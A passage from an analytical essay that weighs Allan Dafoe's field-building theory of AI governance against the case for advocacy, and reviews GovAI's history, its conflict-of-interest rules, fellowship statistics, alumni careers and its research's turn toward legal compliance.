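The 80% figure therefore describes the field in 2020, and Dafoe would expect it to change. When a legislature is about to vote on rules for AI companies, a well-drafted clause may be worth more than another fellowship. But the people who can draft that clause on short notice also become more valuable then, as Oppenheimer's consultants did, so the papers' share of the total value may rise less than the footnote suggests.

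### Influence without agreed aims

Training advisers and getting them into positions of influence is useful only if they give good advice. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, said in 2021 that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and that they agreed on very little. They disagreed even about whether faster or slower progress in AI would reduce the danger. If experts do not know which goals to pursue, giving them more influence could do harm.

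Muehlhauser nevertheless recommended something close to Dafoe's approach. He thought one good option was to spend years building credibility and experience while continuing to study the problem. People who did so would be well placed during an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years when the most important decisions might be made.

A simple example shows why this can make sense. Suppose an official could push through a policy that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. If she acts now, the expected value is zero. If she first learns which it is, and acts only if the policy is good, the expected value is half of 10, or 5. In this example, her influence has a positive expected value only if she can learn whether the policy is good before she has to decide.

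Muehlhauser was not confident about the learning. He cautioned that several people, including himself, had spent years trying to work out which goals were worth pursuing, without clearly making much progress. When a reader suggested the modest goal of equipping people in power to make good decisions about AI, he replied that there was no consensus even on that, though some of the doubters thought it unimportant rather than harmful. By 2023 he was somewhat more confident. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe quotes him as tentatively favouring some policies by then, and complains that a tentative stance was no longer appropriate by 2025.

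### Research or advocacy

Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. He estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. In his view, people already understand well enough why AI companies have bad incentives, but the political effort to change those incentives is missing.

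Green-Lowe argues in part that if research does good by making advocates more effective, its value depends on how many advocates there are. A paper that makes each advocate 1% more effective adds the equivalent of half an advocate to a group of 50, and of five advocates to a group of 500. In the introduction to his series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he accepts that a new field needs some abstract research, but he thinks the field has largely completed that work.

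Green-Lowe also challenges Dafoe's assumption that research is a good way to acquire useful skills and contacts. He compares a researcher who hopes to become good at politics with a trainee paediatrician who only publishes articles. A reputation for expertise may earn an introduction to a politician, but somebody then has to keep in touch, learn what the politician cares about and come back with something useful, and most researchers have neither the time nor the inclination. The two agree that people and relationships matter a great deal but disagree about whether research is a good way to develop them, and neither has measured whether it is.

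Several readers objected. One argued that advocates had worked so closely with the Biden administration that they turned Republicans against a previously neutral cause. Green-Lowe blamed the decision to work with only one party, not advocacy itself, and said advocates should insist on sponsors from both. Another reader pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that reached the US vice-president, and said that most of the work behind it was research. Green-Lowe replied that the main text works as advocacy, with the research on separate pages for anyone who wants to check it. His description is fair, but the example still supports Dafoe's view, because careful research helped get people to listen.

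Green-Lowe had a stake in the conclusion, since the series began partly as an appeal for donations to his organisation. His argument also depends on the field knowing what to advocate. He makes a reasonable case for modest measures, such as requiring a company to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before it releases a billion-dollar model. The case for shifting money is weaker on questions like whether to slow AI down, where a mistaken campaign could do serious damage and Muehlhauser's worry still applies.

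### Slow investments and short timelines

Training people also takes time. Suppose the decisive period is equally likely to begin in two years or in ten. A programme that needs five years to produce a competent adviser will be in time only if the period begins in ten, while someone who is already competent can help in either case. Muehlhauser thought such a period was most likely to begin between 2025 and 2060, and several forecasters now expect it to come near the start of that range.

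Some funders still favour long-term investment in people. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that many of the people larger organisations, including GovAI, would hire next could do more good by founding or joining groups that bring others into the field. This goes further than Dafoe, who saw the field's growth largely as a by-product of research.

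Under Bergal's post, a commenter who expected AI to surpass top experts by 2028 said they would already be giving lower priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Someone replied that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to be useful, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge, and that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes through their research. The last point is a stronger version of Dafoe's claim, and the person gave no more evidence for it than Dafoe did.

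There is some evidence that recruitment works. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. The survey could not show how many would have entered the field anyway. It also covers only the first stage of Dafoe's model, building assets, and does not show that anyone made a better decision as a result.

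If timelines are short, it makes sense to favour assets that are nearly ready. A mid-career lawyer who can move into AI policy next month is then a better investment than a first-year student, and a draft law is a better one than a theory of regulation. Dafoe's view in a footnote is consistent with this, as he lists urgency among the conditions under which he expects written answers to become more valuable.

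### Advising from inside a company

Dafoe gave a later version of his theory in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, after he had joined Google DeepMind. He had previously advised two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, informally. He said that an adviser can do more from inside a company, because he understands the decisions its leaders face and can reach many more of the people who make them. History had taught him that a great deal depends in a crisis on who is "in the room" and what ideas they bring. He had used the same phrase in the essay about the diplomacy of 1946, but in the interview the room could be inside a company.

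He also made a point that the essay had left out, that besides advising powerful people, one can help the right people become powerful. He wanted leaders who understand the stakes, care about safety, have the technical and organisational skill to carry out their intentions, and are wise enough to make hard decisions under uncertainty. He thought Hassabis and Legg were extremely impressive in these respects.

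The addition makes the theory more demanding, because an adviser can correct bad policy advice but may not be able to undo having helped the wrong person gain power. Dafoe was also praising the leaders of his employer, and outsiders can do little to check his judgement. Even if he is right about their character, his own work on competition suggests that a wise chief executive with rivals close behind may have little freedom to act on good advice.

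## How GovAI grew, and what its record shows

Dafoe's own group, GovAI, is the closest thing to a test of the field-building model. It was already training people when he wrote the essay, has trained far more since, and publishes some figures on where they went. The test is flawed because there is only one GovAI and nobody can observe how the field would have developed without it.

### The break with Oxford

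In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Oxford told the group that he could not hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university centre depended on his appointment. GovAI announced in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* (2021) that it would leave Oxford and become an independent nonprofit. It had considered this before, because a nonprofit would have less administration and most of GovAI's members already worked elsewhere. GovAI referred potential recruits to Dafoe's essay for its theory of impact.

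GovAI at first described Dafoe as a continuing co-leader. By the time GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel, who had been in the original research group at Yale, was its acting director. Dafoe became president, an advisory position, while running a strategy and governance team at DeepMind. In the annual report for 2021, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had raised $3.8 million and that leaving Oxford had given it more freedom to hire, raise money and develop programmes. GovAI planned to use some of that freedom for more field building, such as an annual conference and prizes for student research, while its core research stayed much the same.

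Garfinkel still runs GovAI. Dafoe is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind, and GovAI's *Team* page (2026) lists him as an affiliate.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

One reader of the announcement objected that if a DeepMind employee helped lead GovAI, the group would have a severe conflict of interest in anything it did, or avoided doing, about regulation, because regulation of AI companies can affect Alphabet's share price. The concern about avoided work is harder to answer, because there is no record of papers that were never written.

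The reader had also claimed that Alphabet must try to maximise its share price, but later withdrew this as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong. The main objection does not depend on this claim, because an employee has reasons not to embarrass an employer whatever the company owes its shareholders.

GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation. It planned to have a board on which no single sector (industry, policy or academia) held a majority, and people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, for example if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsible they were. It also pointed out that its policy work had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. This offers little reassurance, because a group afraid of offending AI companies would also avoid that question. But the habit began before Dafoe took his new job, so the job cannot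 explain it.

GovAI later put its rules in writing in a *conflict of interest* policy. Under the policy, Garfinkel had the final say on most matters and Dafoe chaired the advisory board. Anyone with a moderate or strong conflict would have to withdraw from the decision, and anyone with a strong conflict would also have to keep their opinions to themselves. GovAI did not accept donations from for-profit organisations. The reader welcomed this but wanted a rule against accepting them in future as well, because even the hope of a grant can influence people.

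The reader also hoped that GovAI would stay open about its funders, and GovAI's record on this is mixed. When the reader asked about a donor named in the 2021 report, GovAI removed the name, saying the donor wished to remain anonymous. It confirmed only that the donor was a nonprofit funded from outside the AI industry.

Dafoe left the board in 2024, as GovAI completed its separation from the charity that had handled its finances, which removed the most direct conflict of interest. A less direct one remains, because GovAI advises AI companies on their safety policies and some of its fellows go on to work for them. A fellow who hopes for a job at Google DeepMind has a reason to avoid criticizing the company, and a rule about withdrawing from decisions is unlikely to cover that. There is some evidence that GovAI researchers are still willing to criticize companies. In 2025 they raised concerns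 about company policies that allow safeguards to be weakened in response to a competitor's release, which could lead to the kind of race Dafoe had warned about.

### Applications, fellows and money

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship in which people new to AI governance carry out a supervised project, attend seminars and meet others in the field. The figures below come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The number of fellows for 2023 is calculated from GovAI's statement that 36 fellows was a 50% increase.

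| Year | Applications | Fellows | Applications per place | Full-time staff at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 28 | about 20 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 | 30 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 | 40 |

In his opening note to the 2025 report, Garfinkel gives the number of fellows as 74 instead of 81. The correct number is probably 81, because GovAI also reports a 125% increase over 2024, when it had 36 fellows.

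GovAI's spending almost doubled, from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025. About 60% of the 2025 total went on staff costs, including fellows' pay, about 20% on offices and equipment, and the rest on other operating costs. GovAI does not divide its spending between research and training, so a funder could not tell from these accounts whether another fellow would be better value than another paper.

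The growth in applications is better evidence of the field's appeal than of the quality of GovAI's training, since more than 99% of applicants in 2024 and 2025 did not get a place. GovAI also noticed that more applicants were in the middle or later part of their careers. These people are more worth supporting if advanced AI will arrive soon.

GovAI has kept expanding in 2026. It planned for about 100 fellows this year and ran a second fellowship in Washington from June to August. It also now offers people who want to start an organisation a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money from partner funders.

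### What became of the fellows

GovAI reports that about 60% of fellows hold a lasting job in AI governance a year after leaving the programme. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. GovAI does not say how many people the figure covers or how it decided which roles count. The figure describes only the earlier, smaller classes, because the 81 fellows of 2025 had not been out for a year when the report appeared.

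In a 2024 survey, GovAI asked alumni more directly about the fellowship's effect. On average, respondents estimated that it had advanced their careers by one year and increased their future impact by 50%. Gaining a year from a three-month programme is a good result, and could matter a lot if the decisive period is close. But both estimates required respondents to imagine their careers without the fellowship. The second also required them to judge how much good they would do, which nobody knows how to measure. Alumni who enjoyed the programme or stayed in the field may also have been more likely to reply.

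Neither figure has a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. Suppose 60 of 100 fellows have jobs in AI governance a year later. If 50 of every 100 people whom GovAI narrowly rejected also have such jobs, the fellowship accounts for about 10 of the 60. If only 10 of every 100 do, it accounts for about 50. GovAI chooses its fellows from a huge pool, presumably for qualities that employers also want, so many of them would probably have done well anyway.

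The field also gains less from a fellow's job when another qualified person would have taken it, because the gain is only the difference between what the two would contribute. This matters less when employers can't fill their posts, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* described governments and companies as struggling to hire or train the experts they needed. GovAI trains such experts and so has an interest in reporting a shortage, but its account is consistent with the number of employers who have since hired them.

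An outside attempt to track the alumni had the same problem. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI. He found that about 80% across all nine were working in AI safety, a category that included governance. Clay warned that he had produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted. His sample also included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field are probably less likely to mention it. His 80% is therefore no reason to think that GovAI's 60% is too low. He said it was still an open question how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

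Clay finds, more reliably, that the programmes share many of their people. About a fifth of the GovAI alumni in his data had done another fellowship, before or after. For example, ERA, another fellowship programme, presents its fellowship on its *Alumni outcomes* page as a turning point for an alumna who then spent a year as a visiting researcher at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. GovAI also lists Microsoft among the places its visiting researchers went in 2025. Both programmes may well have helped her, but a funder who added up their successes would count her twice.

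A job in the field is also not necessarily a good outcome. When a commenter asked Clay how many alumni worked for the leading AI companies, he estimated about 30, or 4.5%, not counting those on safety teams. Someone who thinks these companies are moving too fast might consider some of those 30 jobs harmful. Muehlhauser's complaint that experienced people could not agree on goals applies to the alumni figures too, because people with different goals would judge the same careers differently.

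### Two careers

The careers of a few individuals are probably the most impressive evidence for the field-building model. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. She also advises the prime minister on AI. Dafoe wanted people who had thought carefully about long-term risks to have this kind of access.

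Leung's position shows that someone from a small research group could become an adviser to the prime minister. It does not show how much of the credit belongs to GovAI, since she also worked at OpenAI. She was also one of the group's leaders and did not come through its later fellowships. Her title does not show what she advised or whether the prime minister would have decided differently without her. Judging that would require details of particular decisions, and governments keep most such advice private.

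Markus Anderljung's work is easier to connect to a decision, because he contributed to a public document with practical consequences. While leading GovAI's policy work, he was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The part he worked on deals with models that pose "systemic risk" and explains how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Readers can't tell from the text alone which provisions he changed, or whether another expert would have written much the same thing.

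Anderljung's case also shows how hard it is to separate the product model from the field-building model. The EU needed a written answer and people who knew enough to write one. Anderljung had spent years at GovAI and had been on loan to the UK Cabinet Office. Dafoe would call that experience an asset and the Code a product, but it makes little sense to assign 80% of the credit to either.

Leung and Anderljung are also two of the most successful people in GovAI's network, and both joined when the field was tiny. The typical 2025 fellow entered a much more crowded field and should not expect the same chances.

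### From broad questions to legal compliance

GovAI's research has become much more practical. In 2021 its members published work on economic growth, cryptography, the attempt to control nuclear weapons, and whether AI is a strategic asset like oil. They also surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers about ethics and governance. GovAI described most of its work up to then as fairly foundational.

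By 2024 much of GovAI's work concerned what AI companies should do before they release a model. Several companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will watch for and how they will respond. GovAI researchers wrote about risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a developer should not exceed, and designed a rubric for grading the frameworks. They also worked with the UK institute on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one kind, a developer argues that its model is not good enough at hacking to increase the danger significantly. In November 2024 GovAI and the institute brought together about 100 people to discuss 51 papers on the frameworks.

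A study by Luca Righetti, who led GovAI's work on threats in 2025, shows how specific the questions have become. Companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but regulators can't tell from a test score how many people might die. Righetti used historical cases, expert judgement and forecasting to turn test results into an estimate of deaths. In his main example, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which corresponds to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reached similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain. The estimate is still useful because critics can see which assumptions to dispute.

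GovAI expected much of its 2026 work on risk management to deal with how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. This fits Dafoe's forecast that written answers would become more valuable as problems became clearer and more urgent. Companies need to know what the law requires of them, and a well-connected expert who has written nothing down can give them only limited help.

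But GovAI expanded its training faster than its research. In 2025 its research team grew from 11 to 17, an increase of 55%, while the number of fellows grew by 125%. Dafoe's claim was about where the value lies, not how groups would spend their time, so these figures don't refute it. They don't confirm it either, because an organisation whose founder believed in field building, and whose funders pay for it, will do a lot of it whether or not it works.

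GovAI has changed its training in a way the essay did not anticipate. Dafoe expected research to bring people into the field and make them competent. In 2026 GovAI added an "Applied Track" to its UK fellowship for people with experience in areas such as communications, advocacy, operations and fundraising. They work on non-research projects, some of which come from outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute. GovAI says these skills are now among the most sought after in the field. The new track partly supports Green-Lowe's argument that writing papers is a strange way to learn a job that consists of something else. GovAI has not fully adopted his view, since it still expects its own researchers to deal with policymakers themselves.

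The papers have sometimes had effects of their own. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and colleagues, is about helping machines and people to cooperate. Garfinkel credited it with the creation of a $15 million foundation for research on the subject. A supporter of the product model could count this as a success for a written product, but Dafoe could reply that the result was a new institution to support a field.

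GovAI's research also remains broad, in line with the essay's first claim. Its recent studies of which jobs AI might affect fit the general purpose technology perspective. Its work on "agent infrastructure", shared systems that would identify AI agents, govern their dealings with others and correct the harm they do, fits the AI ecology perspective. But GovAI does not sort its work under Dafoe's headings, and a group that only responded to governments' questions might have chosen similar topics.

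### How much the essay changed

The clearest sign of the essay's influence is GovAI's use of it in 2021. Outside the group, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopted the essay's three perspectives for their paper on existing AI as a risk factor. In both cases, people found the essay useful for explaining their work, but neither case shows that anyone moved money or changed jobs because of it. GovAI was also already running fellowships a year before Dafoe published his argument for them.

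The funders' role is easier to see. Open Philanthropy was already a funder when Dafoe wrote the essay. It provided most of GovAI's early money after GovAI became a nonprofit, and it was still a donor in 2025 under the name Coefficient Giving. GovAI could hardly have grown as it did without such money, however persuasive Dafoe was. Open Philanthropy's staff have made similar arguments for investing in people, but they may have reached that view independently, or Dafoe may have been expressing what people around him already thought.

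Funders and researchers in this field also know one another well. Michael Aird, a GovAI affiliate, directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI. Longview and Coefficient Giving have both proposed projects for GovAI's applied fellows. These ties are not improper, and a funder who knows the work may make better choices. But continued funding is weak evidence of success, because the funders judging the results have close ties to the researchers producing them.

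Progress in AI probably explains most of the growth in interest. Applications rose more than fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024, years after the essay appeared and with no comparable change in GovAI's programme. During 2023, the heads of leading AI companies signed a letter suggesting that future systems could threaten human survival, and GovAI observed that governments and companies now felt pressure to act. New laws then created a need for compliance advice that field building alone could not have produced.

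GovAI can more plausibly take credit for starting early. When governments began to look for experts, people such as Leung and Anderljung had already worked on the subject for years. Dafoe had argued that assets must exist before the decisions that need them, and on this point events went much as he expected. Other organisations might have supplied the experts if GovAI had not, but they too would have had to start before most governments were interested.
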